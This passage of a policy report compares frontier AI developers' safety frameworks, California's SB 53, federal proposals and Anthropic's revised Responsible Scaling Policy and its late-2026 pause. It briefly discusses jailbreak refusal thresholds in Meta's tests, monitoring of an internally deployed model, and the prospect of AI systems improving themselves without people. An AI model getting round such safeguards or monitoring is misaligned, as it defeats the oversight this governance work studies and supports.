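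That answer might fail, because SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", whatever the company calls them. The Preparedness Framework and the RSP both seem to fit. The act doesn't settle whether a company with two such documents has to follow both. California's attorney general could argue that it does, while the company would reply that it had designated only one.

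Even the voluntary text is subject to some legal limits. Both state acts prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. A company could face a fine for claiming in its voluntary framework that it tests every model for weapons knowledge when it knows it does not. It would be much harder to punish a company for abandoning a promise it had made sincerely.

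### The complaint against OpenAI

In an early test of SB 53, the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken both the new law and its own Preparedness Framework over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI could not argue that the Frontier Governance Framework was the only text that counted, because it did not exist yet.

OpenAI's defence that its wording was ambiguous illustrates the incentive. The unclear wording let OpenAI argue that it had not violated its framework. If the framework had plainly stated that high cyber capability alone triggers the disputed safeguards, OpenAI would have had to prove that it applied them.

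The Midas Project could not sue, because only the attorney general can sue a company for violating its framework in California. As of early December 2026, the state does not appear to have fined or sued OpenAI, or to have announced a finding either way. This is weak evidence that OpenAI complied, because a prosecutor might have agreed with OpenAI's reading or might have decided that a disputed sentence and a maximum penalty of $1 million did not justify a long case.

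ARI expects enforcement to depend on press reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's suspicions, because SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The act does make tips easier by barring companies from retaliating against employees who work on critical safety risks and report a violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. The RAISE Act has no such protections, according to CSIS.

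### Proposals for a federal law

A company cannot fix some of these problems by drafting its commitments better, because it can always amend them, cannot give an outsider legal authority over itself, and cannot bind its competitors. Several proposals in 2026 would have the US government fix these problems.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August, addresses the first problem most directly. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for frameworks and revise them regularly, but could never let the safety margin fall. Companies could still loosen promises that went beyond the minimum. They would have to state their thresholds as model behaviour or test results, explain why their tests are good enough, and specify the conditions under which they would stop. Development or deployment would halt until a company and the regulator resolved any disagreement about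 whether a safeguard was adequate.

Government examiners would check whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework meets the standards. Checking the framework itself would remove much of the advantage of vague wording, because an examiner could reject "appropriate safeguards" as inadequate before anyone argued about compliance. Private auditors could later take over some of the compliance checks, but government examiners would still judge the frameworks. Companies would pay the auditors through a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.

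ARI would also let senior officials order an immediate halt to a dangerous activity. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

The whole scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This gives Congress a reason to reconsider rules for a technology that will have changed greatly, but it also means the safeguards could lapse because Congress did nothing. ARI's design would limit the harm because it leaves state laws in place and excuses companies only from state duties already covered by an equally protective federal rule. If the federal scheme lapsed, those state duties would apply again.

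OpenAI's own proposal, made on 2 June, would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models before release. Every covered developer would then have an outside evaluator that it could not dismiss. But the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found in a detailed critique that CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency would provide almost no check. Under the redrafted exception clause, by contrast, a slow review delays the company, because no response from the approvers counts as a refusal.

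The critique also warns that OpenAI's plan would replace state AI laws with a federal system that relies on tests, definitions and assessors that don't exist yet. For example, several duties depend on the term "severe risk", which has no definition. If Congress overrode the state laws before these were ready, companies might for a time have no enforceable duty to follow a framework.

Eight days later, Anthropic took a different position on blocking. The Institute for Security and Technology describes Anthropic's proposal as a testing system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could stop or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. No developer has yet given an outside evaluator such a veto, and the government's veto would also apply to companies that never offered one.

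In November, Anthropic's chief executive set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants the law to cover risk assessments, tests and audits, and embedded evaluators. He also proposes measures to pace frontier AI in general and speed limits to stop full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors without people.

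A company can adopt the first three alone, and Anthropic has already begun to. A law would prevent companies from withdrawing them when they became inconvenient, and would require their rivals to accept them too. The last two depend much more on legislation. A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead and achieve nothing else, which is the reason companies give for their exceptions about competitors. They would have far less need for such exceptions if the government enforced a speed limit on every developer.

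## Which developers have adopted which devices?

No law yet requires most of the six devices, so a framework usually contains one only if its developer chose to include it. The most detailed comparison of the frameworks is still SaferAI's study, in which Stelling and colleagues scored them on 65 criteria and gave a reason for each of the 780 scores.

### How the scoring works

The idea of grading companies' frameworks is slightly older. In 2024 Alaga and colleagues at GovAI proposed a rubric of seven criteria, such as robustness, each graded from A to F, but did not apply it to any company. Stelling and colleagues built on the GovAI team's argument that public grades can push companies to improve, but thought a word like "robustness" does not specify what a company should write. They took their criteria from Campos and colleagues, who had adapted the practices of older high-risk industries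 to AI.

The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the company's decisions. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths. A company that never mentions the subject scores 0 percent, one that gives limited information scores 25 percent, and only an exemplary clause scores 100 percent. A commitment that says "we may" scores lower than one that says "we will".

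The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index is more recent, covering evidence up to 3 June 2026. Reviewers from a panel of seven outside experts graded safety frameworks as one of six subjects.

| Developer | SaferAI study, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
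| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded |

SaferAI's ratings and the index both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. But they are not fully independent, because the index used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, and its own reviewers did only the grading. Some of the grades are also out of date. Anthropic and xAI have published new versions since 3 June, and SaferAI updated its company ratings in July.

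The other four developers in the SaferAI study were G42 (24%), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework.

A developer that copied the best existing clause on every criterion would score 54 percent. This is the average of its scores in the four groups of criteria, which would range from 39 percent for analysing risks to 75 percent for governance. Copying would help most in governance, where the median score is only 20 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance rules from banks and airlines, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

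Some of the best clauses come from companies that few people consider leaders. For 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI received the top score. G42 promises a yearly external audit of whether it follows its framework, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, gives the final decision on risky systems to its board or the board's risk committee. Companies with less capable models may find such promises easier to make, since they are less likely to have to act on them.

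The study covers what companies wrote, not what they did. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card. Companies can also do more than their texts promise. All twelve developers scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, but Anthropic has since given up any veto over METR's findings, in an arrangement it announced separately from the RSP. The scores also don't measure how good a clause is, so a company can score well for having a threshold even if it is set far too high.

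### Commitments that got weaker

Two companies changed their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and in both cases some promises became looser without a clear explanation.

xAI's draft of February 2025 promised that outside testers would try to break its safeguards, and that xAI would tell law enforcement immediately about certain threats. In the August version, xAI dropped the promise of outside testing and said only that it "may" notify the authorities. It also removed specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

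Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that could be responsible for decisions. Version 3.0 replaced those names, which readers now ask for, with "appropriate governance function", a phrase critics still complain about. Version 3.0 also dropped an example figure, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace, from its threshold for AI research, and began to allow comparisons with competitors' models in release decisions.

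Neither company's changes prove that it became less careful, because public wording can get looser while internal practice stays the same or improves.

The study also found few people with the power to refuse management. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only OpenAI and Naver scored above 25 percent for a board committee that oversees risk. Most developers would have to create the role of approver before they could adopt external sign-off.

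### Meta adds numbers

Meta published version 2 of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in April 2026, after the study. It names tests and scores for several dangers, which brings it closer to pre-registration than any other current text described here.

For cyberattacks, Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate stays below 75 percent in every category, Meta concludes that the risk is "moderate or lower". If the rate reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model "high" and will not deploy it as proposed before finishing harder, more realistic tests. The initial test is quite sensitive, because a model with only a 13 percent chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt would solve it at least once in ten attempts about 75 percent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). The provisional rating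 is also a good idea, because it prevents Meta from avoiding a bad result by leaving the harder tests unfinished.

Meta's figures for biological weapons are much more lenient. On a set of questions called BioTIER, the model has to refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent of the time when testers use typical methods of getting around its safeguards. Critics can work out what these figures permit only because Meta published them. If each attempt had an independent 40 percent chance of a safe answer, someone who tried three times would get at least one unsafe answer 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.4³). However, an unsafe answer may fall well short of a recipe for a weapon, and Meta says it may hold more capable models to higher standards.

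Meta calls some of these figures illustrative, says it has no fixed set of tests for every model, and files no dated record with anyone outside the company, so it has adopted only part of pre-registration. It does keep certain tests from the teams that train its models, which makes it harder to train a model to pass them.

Meta also defines its terms at some length, separating five kinds of deployment that range from use by its own staff to the release of a model's weights. One of them, a trial with a small percentage of users, requires a preliminary risk assessment if the model is likely to be more capable in dangerous areas than earlier ones. But the central definition doesn't clarify how much a model would have to contribute to a catastrophe to cross the "high" threshold. A model crosses it if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, which Meta defines as being "a material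 factor" in one.

Meta records in its change log that it replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" as the response to a "critical" model. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers counted this kind of change as backsliding on pause commitments, while Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new framework "more rigorous". There is some support for both views. Under the old version, Meta had to stop only if it could not mitigate the risk, so the new label changes less than it seems. Meta also lowered the main trigger, since a model previously counted as high or critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. However, Meta may now continue developing a critical model if the risks are "within acceptable levels", and it decides what is acceptable.

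Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to deploy a model. The board oversees compliance in general but doesn't have to approve a release. For each major release, Meta promises a "preparedness report" that gives its reasons for deploying the model and, where it safely can, its reasons for any redactions. The report would make an override harder to hide, although Meta doesn't promise to label it as one.

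Meta will update the framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if it has reason to think the text is inadequate or that Meta isn't following it. It will justify each change in a "timely" update. The word "timely" doesn't set a waiting period, and no rule or exception expires if Meta misses the yearly date.

### xAI takes them out

xAI went the other way. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, had two numerical conditions for deploying a model. It had to answer fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The second condition was very weak, since a model that lied in 49 percent of cases would have passed. But an outsider who ran MASK could have checked it.

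Neither number appears in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June. xAI now says it will develop or release a model only if the risks are "acceptable". The framework mentions criteria, risk tiers and safety margins but gives no values for them, and it says the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

The new text is firmer in one respect, because it drops the December sentence that let xAI decide that the benefits of a release outweighed the risks identified by a particular benchmark. But the word "acceptable" still allows the same decision, and xAI no longer has to acknowledge that a benchmark result weighed against the release.

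The governance section of xAI's framework is two sentences long and names no decision-maker. xAI promises to review the framework "periodically" and expects significant changes, but the framework has no change log or notice period.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia

METR and Stelling and colleagues describe the frameworks that these three companies had in 2025. The companies may have revised them since.

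Microsoft sorts models into four risk levels and defines each by the people a model could help. One way for a model to reach the "high" level for weapons is to give "meaningful uplift" to someone with, for example, a science education who wants to build a known weapon. This definition is fairly clear about who is helped but not about how much help counts. Microsoft chose "qualitative capability thresholds" for their flexibility, so the framework sets no fixed scores. Designated senior executives make the decisions. Microsoft also subjects the framework to internal audit, reviews it every six months, and publishes each model's risk classification. The classification shows how dangerous Microsoft thinks a model is but doesn't explain why Microsoft released it despite the risk.

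Amazon is specific about security and vague about most other things. It spends nearly three pages on protecting its models from theft and names encryption standards, which earned it the top score in the study for security measures. But when a model crosses a danger threshold, Amazon promises only "appropriate safeguards". The team that tests the model reports the result to the company's lawyers, the Chief Security Officer and the senior vice president in charge of developing the model, who has an obvious interest in releasing it.

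Nvidia calculates risk by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability. Staff can use the formula to see which factors to consider, but METR lists no capability thresholds in Nvidia's framework, so a pre-registered test would have no threshold to measure against. Nvidia has teams with the authority to "intervene", though they are part of the company. It also promises regular safety drills, which is an unusual and useful commitment.

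### Developers and devices

In the table, "partly" means a company has adopted only part of a device or has hedged it heavily. "None reported" means neither METR nor Stelling and colleagues describe such a clause, which is weaker evidence of its absence than finding no such clause in the full text of the company's commitments.

| Developer and date of text | Defined terms | Pre-registration | External sign-off | Public justification | Notice period | Sunset review |
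|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Partly: "significantly redacted" | Absent: no advance detail on tests | Partly: board and LTBT vote if marginal risk is decisive | Partly: Risk Reports | Absent: may publish on the day | Absent |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Partly: "severe harm" | Absent: tests and scores left open | Absent: board committee may step in | Partly: must acknowledge lowered safeguards | Absent | Absent: yearly review only |
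| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Partly: kinds of deployment | Absent: alert thresholds have no values | Absent: approver not named | Absent: "aims" to tell authorities | Absent | Absent: yearly review only |
| Meta, April 2026 | Partly: kinds of deployment | Partly: some tests and scores | Absent: executives decide | Partly: preparedness reports | Absent: "timely" update | Absent: yearly update only |
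| xAI, June 2026 | Absent: "acceptable" undefined | Absent: scores removed | Absent: approver not named | Absent | Absent | Absent: periodic review only |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Partly: four risk levels | Absent: qualitative thresholds | Absent: executives decide | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Amazon, 2025 | Partly: security standards | None reported | Absent: results go to executives | None reported | None reported | None reported |
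| Nvidia, 2025 | Partly: formula for risk | Absent: no thresholds | Absent: internal teams | None reported | None reported | None reported |

No developer has fully adopted any of the six devices. Defined terms are the most common, and seven of the eight companies define at least some of their terms. The companies tend to define the danger more carefully than their own duties. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't say when a risk is "sufficiently minimized".

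Three companies have partly adopted public justification. Only Anthropic has partly adopted external sign-off, although Naver's rule that the board or its risk committee decides is similar, and only Meta has partly adopted pre-registration. None of the five current texts contains a notice period or a sunset review, possibly because so few people have asked for them; companies have adopted at least part of every device that critics regularly request.

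A company could go further than any of the eight developers by combining Google DeepMind's definitions of deployment, Meta's provisional rating for partly tested models, Anthropic's double vote and OpenAI's public acknowledgement. It would still have to write the last two devices from scratch.

Several important developers have not published a framework. The Future of Life Institute names Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Mistral and Zhipu promised one at Seoul in 2024, while DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. Z.ai and Alibaba received a D-, and Mistral and DeepSeek received an F. Proposals to tighten a framework's clauses don't apply to a company without a framework, and such a company can't break commitments it never made. Stelling and colleagues list four more signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute.

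### Before and after the law

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. All twelve developers in the SaferAI study had published a framework by then, so the act did not create the practice. OpenAI promised to acknowledge lowered safeguards in April 2025, before the signing. Anthropic's vote by the board and Long-Term Benefit Trust appears in a later text, but no law requires it.

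Meta's new version looks more like a response to SB 53. Its reports at release, published reasons for changes, yearly update and anonymous channel for employees all resemble duties in the law. Its test scores go beyond what the law requires.

xAI's documents follow the legal calendar even more closely. The December 2025 version came out two days before SB 53 took effect and declares that it complies with the act. The June 2026 version borrows its vocabulary from the EU's code of practice, and xAI issued it about a month before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

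xAI dropped its two numbers, as one would expect if legal liability makes companies vaguer. From January, xAI could have been fined for breaking either condition, and by July both were gone. But xAI was already loosening its promises before the law existed. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published almost six weeks before the signing, described its numerical thresholds as ones that it "may utilize". Meta added numbers after the act took effect, so the law did not push both companies in the same direction. The justification that SB 53 requires for a material change might help to settle whether liability was the cause, but the June framework does not contain one.

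## What does tighter wording cost, and when does it backfire?

Anthropic had made some of the firmest promises in the industry, and on 24 February 2026 it withdrew the best known of them. In version 3.0 of its RSP, it dropped the promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that the old commitments had begun to distort Anthropic's safety work. His critics think a company has not promised much if it can drop the promise when keeping it becomes difficult.

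### From a promise to pause to a list of goals

In its first RSP, Anthropic plainly committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for their level. Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The promise was always conditional, because the policy had an exception for reckless rivals and the board could amend it.

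Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. On its own, Anthropic will keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they already are. Its recommendations for the whole industry go much further and include security that could stop a state from stealing a model's weights. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals had weaker ones. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

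The new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals, and Anthropic will publicly grade its own progress on them. One goal is to find more weaknesses in its own systems than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic says these are not "hard commitments", so missing one doesn't delay a model. The company also began publishing Risk Reports, in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

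Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and US policy had shifted from regulation towards competitiveness. It also doubted that any company could meet the requirements at the highest levels alone. The think tank RAND says that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

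Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the higher levels so that it could easily meet them, but it decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Holding a company to its promises gives it a reason to promise less, a drawback that critics of loose wording rarely mention.

### Karnofsky's case against tight commitments

Karnofsky's first objection is that nobody can foresee which safeguards will matter. Committing to a safeguard makes it harder for a company to change course later, which helps if the safeguard was the right one but does harm if it wasn't. When he promoted the first policies, he assumed companies would refuse anything unachievable and revise the rest as they learned. He did not expect people to treat the text as fixed.

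A bad rule also takes time from the people who care most about safety, because they usually do the work it creates. If a safeguard seems unreasonable to the staff who have to build it, they may meet the literal requirements and ignore its purpose. Others in the company may come to resent safety rules in general. Karnofsky therefore wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". He says he doesn't value the business goals for their own sake, but thinks ignoring them produces a backlash.

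His third objection is that requiring a pause can make the assessment that triggers it less honest. If crossing a threshold means a pause that could badly damage the company, everyone involved has a reason to find that the model has not crossed it.

Finally, Karnofsky thinks that a company that paused alone would let others take the lead. He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would gain by cooperating, because he believes some companies close behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He adds that a company is more credible when it calls for a general slowdown while it is ahead. He has described in a private document circumstances in which pausing alone would be right. But they depend on the politics at the time and on what evidence would persuade people, and he doubts that anyone could turn them into a reliable rule.

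### What the old policy did inside Anthropic

Karnofsky supports this with three experiences from inside the company. The first went well. To stop people from tricking its models into helping with weapons, Anthropic had to build filters into its products and keep them fast and cheap. It also had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the partners who sell its models to run the same filters. These jobs belonged to departments with different managers and priorities. Because the RSP had made the goal public, the Responsible Scaling Officer could bring the departments together. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved such strong protection without something like the RSP, though he is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

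The RSP had mixed effects on security. It led Anthropic to limit how fast data can leave its network, which slows the theft of a file as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable bet, but he worries that the focus on a few prominent measures drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would protect against more kinds of attack.

Staff also disagreed about what the security standard meant. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others thought it didn't cover such people. Karnofsky considers the stricter version unrealistic in the time available, and thinks the company probably met the looser one without its most prominent new measure. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied the standard, Anthropic amended it to exclude sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky's account suggests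 that Anthropic might well have failed the old version, and that clearer wording would have helped the company because its staff were working towards two different goals.

The approach failed at the next level up. Anthropic's leaders thought a model had a reasonable chance of reaching that level within two years, and staff understood it to require protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing, possibly for years. The team could gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline came late. The urgency that had driven the earlier work was gone. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous abilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

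Karnofsky concludes that a goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, as a runner does better by chasing a personal record than a world record. His firsthand account is useful evidence, but he had been arguing for the rewrite for a year, and outsiders can't check most of it. His best example is also a fairly tight commitment that worked. He thinks it worked because everyone knew the leadership wanted the goal met, not because of the threat of a pause. But Anthropic had both at the time, so its experience can't show how well the leadership's support would work without the threat.

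### The case for holding companies to their word

The critics objected that people had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause. Few of them wanted the company to pause merely because it had said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and said Anthropic should never have published it. Mowshowitz was glad that the company announced the change early instead of on the day it wanted to release a dangerous model.

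Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company in advance. Some said Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not keep out state-backed hackers. When a critic wrote in an online discussion that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear". After Anthropic rewrote the RSP, Hubinger said he had only meant that the policy stated its conditions, not that they would never change.

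Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued that Anthropic had used the promise to dismiss critics and recruit people who worried about safety. He also thought it had used the promise to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, partly agreed. He said the RSP had played some role in recruitment, and that the early text and many employees' statements had made it sound far more ironclad than it was, which showed "pretty poor judgement". He disputed the point about regulation because he thinks the voluntary rules were meant to show lawmakers what would work.

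Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the false impression. But he wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a promise is bad. Mowshowitz answers that public anger at a broken promise was the enforcement mechanism, so asking people not to be angry removes it. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger. Anthropic holds most of the evidence about whether a looser rule would be safe, so it will win most arguments in which outsiders have to show that it wouldn't. A presumption against loosening partly offsets that advantage.

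Critics can also use Karnofsky's point about pressure against him. A pause loses the company time and money whether or not a rule requires it. The new policy shifts some of the resulting pressure from the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold to the executives who decide whether to continue anyway. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that a company can ever decide to leave the race once it has decided that its participation makes the race better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, said he could not recall one keeping a promise to do something safe and expensive later, apart from a partial exception at DeepMind.

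Chris Painter of METR warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger may rise a little with each model but never cause alarm at any one moment because there is no fixed line. A Risk Report can describe the rise, but someone still has to decide when the danger is too high.

Karnofsky answers much of this by arguing that no text will make an unwilling company safe, because leaders who don't care about the risk will drop a strict commitment as soon as it matters. This is less convincing now than it was in 2023. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so even unwilling leaders have to amend a strict text before they can ignore it.

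### GovAI's three options

Williams and Freund set out three choices that Anthropic had:

1. It could have kept the promise and paused when it lacked adequate safeguards. It would then have fallen behind and, in its own view, lost its ability to do useful safety research.
2. It could have kept the promise and used the exception for reckless rivals when the time came. That would have rewarded it for arguing that its own models added little risk.
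3. It could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures such as the Risk Reports.

They prefer the third because they think honesty about a constraint is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They first reacted rather negatively to the rewrite, and they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. It troubled them less than it troubled others, partly because they had never expected the company to pause.

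The second option looks worst because Anthropic would have judged its own claim about added risk. With an outside approver, as in the redrafted clause, the company would still have wanted to call the risk small, but it would have had to convince someone who gained nothing from agreeing. Williams and Freund don't consider that version. Qualified approvers would still have been hard to find, but requiring one might have let Anthropic keep its promise without a ruinous pause or a convenient excuse.

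They suggest some firm promises that Anthropic could easily have added. It could have committed to minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing any model above a certain level. Neither promise depends on what rivals do or requires anyone to predict which safeguard will matter in 2028. A company's good reasons for dropping its promise to pause may not justify avoiding firm commitments altogether.

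Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own rules without adding Risk Reports. Meta softened its response to critical models in April, but it also promised new reports, and nobody has shown that it was following Anthropic.

### Which devices create the pressure?

Karnofsky's argument about honesty is strongest when a finding has a large, automatic consequence. Suppose staff think a model is 70 percent likely to have crossed a threshold. Their managers will probably accept that finding if it leads to a week of extra tests, but will ask them to be certain if it leads to a year's pause.

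Anthropic's conduct gives this some support. Karnofsky believed that crossing the top threshold for automated AI research would have forced a pause or a slowdown under the old RSP. The new RSP requires neither, and in November the company declared the threshold met. It might have been slower to do so if that had meant stopping its training runs. But METR had published its own assessment five days earlier, and Anthropic made the announcement in a securities filing, where hiding bad news can be illegal. Either fact could explain its candour as well as the new policy does.

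Most of the six devices don't attach such a consequence to a finding. Defined terms and pre-registration make it harder to give in to the pressure, because staff can't reinterpret a word or switch tests once they know the result. External sign-off moves the decision to people who don't lose money by refusing. Public justification adds a penalty, but it is mainly embarrassment.

A notice period has little effect on the assessment. The objection about foresight is more relevant, since a mistaken rule would stay in force for at least 60 more days. That drawback is real but modest by Karnofsky's own standard. He says he wants some friction when Anthropic changes its policy, but less than he met with version 3.0, which took about a year. Sunset reviews partly address the same objection, because they make a company revisit decisions it made when it knew less.

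Karnofsky could still object to one fixed consequence in the redrafted clause. If a model triggers an alarm, the company must have working safeguards before it deploys the model, and no exception can last more than 270 days. That seems defensible for misuse by customers, because Anthropic has shown that strong filters are achievable and the rule delays a release without stopping research. If a drafter copied the clause but required protection against theft by a powerful state instead of filters, the company would face the same impossible demand that Anthropic faced in 2025, and the same temptation to set the alarm threshold too high.

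A drafter could therefore reserve the automatic stop for safeguards that the company has a realistic chance of building. For other safeguards, the drafter could require disclosure and leave the decision to an outside approver. But the most dangerous models may be the ones that no achievable safeguard makes safe, and people most want an automatic stop for those models. If an automatic stop distorts the company's judgment, and leaving it out lets the company continue, better drafting won't solve the problem. Anthropic says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide whether each developer's case for safety is good enough.

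### Promises that depend on rivals

A company could try to answer the objection about racing by promising to be careful only if its rivals are careful too, or only while it is ahead. Anthropic makes some promises of this kind in Appendix A of the RSP.

One promise applies if Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Williams and Freund describe another promise, under which Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is more effective and the cost is comparable.

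The first promise is stricter than its place in an appendix suggests, because it restores the duty to pause when a company would lose the least by pausing. For example, a company that is a year ahead can wait six months and still be first.

But it may never apply. After the November announcement, Anthropic is arguably about to have a highly capable model, but the second condition is much harder to meet. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as writing that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that it is alone when its rivals are so close and most of their work is hidden.

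As written, the clause releases Anthropic from its duty to delay when it is uncertain about its rivals. Reversing the burden of proof would make the duty apply unless Anthropic had clear evidence that a competitor was about to catch up. Anthropic would then sometimes delay when a rival was already ahead, so it would probably reject that version. A compromise would require a short delay when the evidence is unclear and a longer one when the lead is certain.

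Someone also has to check the evidence. Where Anthropic knows too little about its rivals, it will use its "best judgment", and the appendix doesn't require anyone outside the company to confirm its conclusion. METR now has people working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it could say whether one is far ahead without revealing either company's secrets. Its agreements would have to allow that use of confidential information, and competition lawyers would want to review it. METR would also need similar access to Google DeepMind and the leading Chinese developers, which is a much larger obstacle.

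A condition based on rivals' published commitments would be far easier to verify than one based on their models. For example, Anthropic could promise to follow a strict rule from the day that four named competitors publish the same rule, which anyone could check by reading the four documents. Each company could sign without fear of being the only one. However, a competitor might sign and then cheat. If Karnofsky is right that some companies would welcome a rival's pause, at least one of the four might never sign, in which case the rule would never take effect, though the public would at least know which company had blocked it.

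Karnofsky expects the appendix to do little good or harm. He sees it as a signal of intentions, and says solving a coordination problem would need a different mechanism. Mowshowitz thinks a company whose promise depends on other companies should state that prominently from the start, because doing so gives the others a reason to join. The old RSP put the condition in a footnote.

### The pause of November 2026

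Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had paused, nine months after it gave up its promise to do so. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several steps, which some news reports conflated. The table draws on *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), and Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which reproduces a TechCrunch report.

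| What Anthropic held back | Why | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | The filters against misuse were not good enough for more capable models. | When Anthropic has improved the filters |
| Pretraining, the first main stage of training, of its next model | It wanted better security for the weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably acts as intended. | In January at the earliest, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied |
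| Full use of one frontier model inside the company | It was still testing the model and strengthening its monitoring. | No date announced |
| Use of a new frontier model to improve later models | Researchers need time to study the model first. | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

Anthropic decides when each of these ends. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could restart releases at any time. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to vote only if the decision relied heavily enough on marginal risk.

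The release pause has the same form as an old if-then commitment. Anthropic judged that a safeguard was no longer adequate for its models, and it stopped releasing new ones until the safeguard had improved enough. The RSP did not require this pause. In version 3.4, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that Appendix A doesn't cover, and Amodei describes the steps as voluntary and says the company hopes "to formalize" them "over time".

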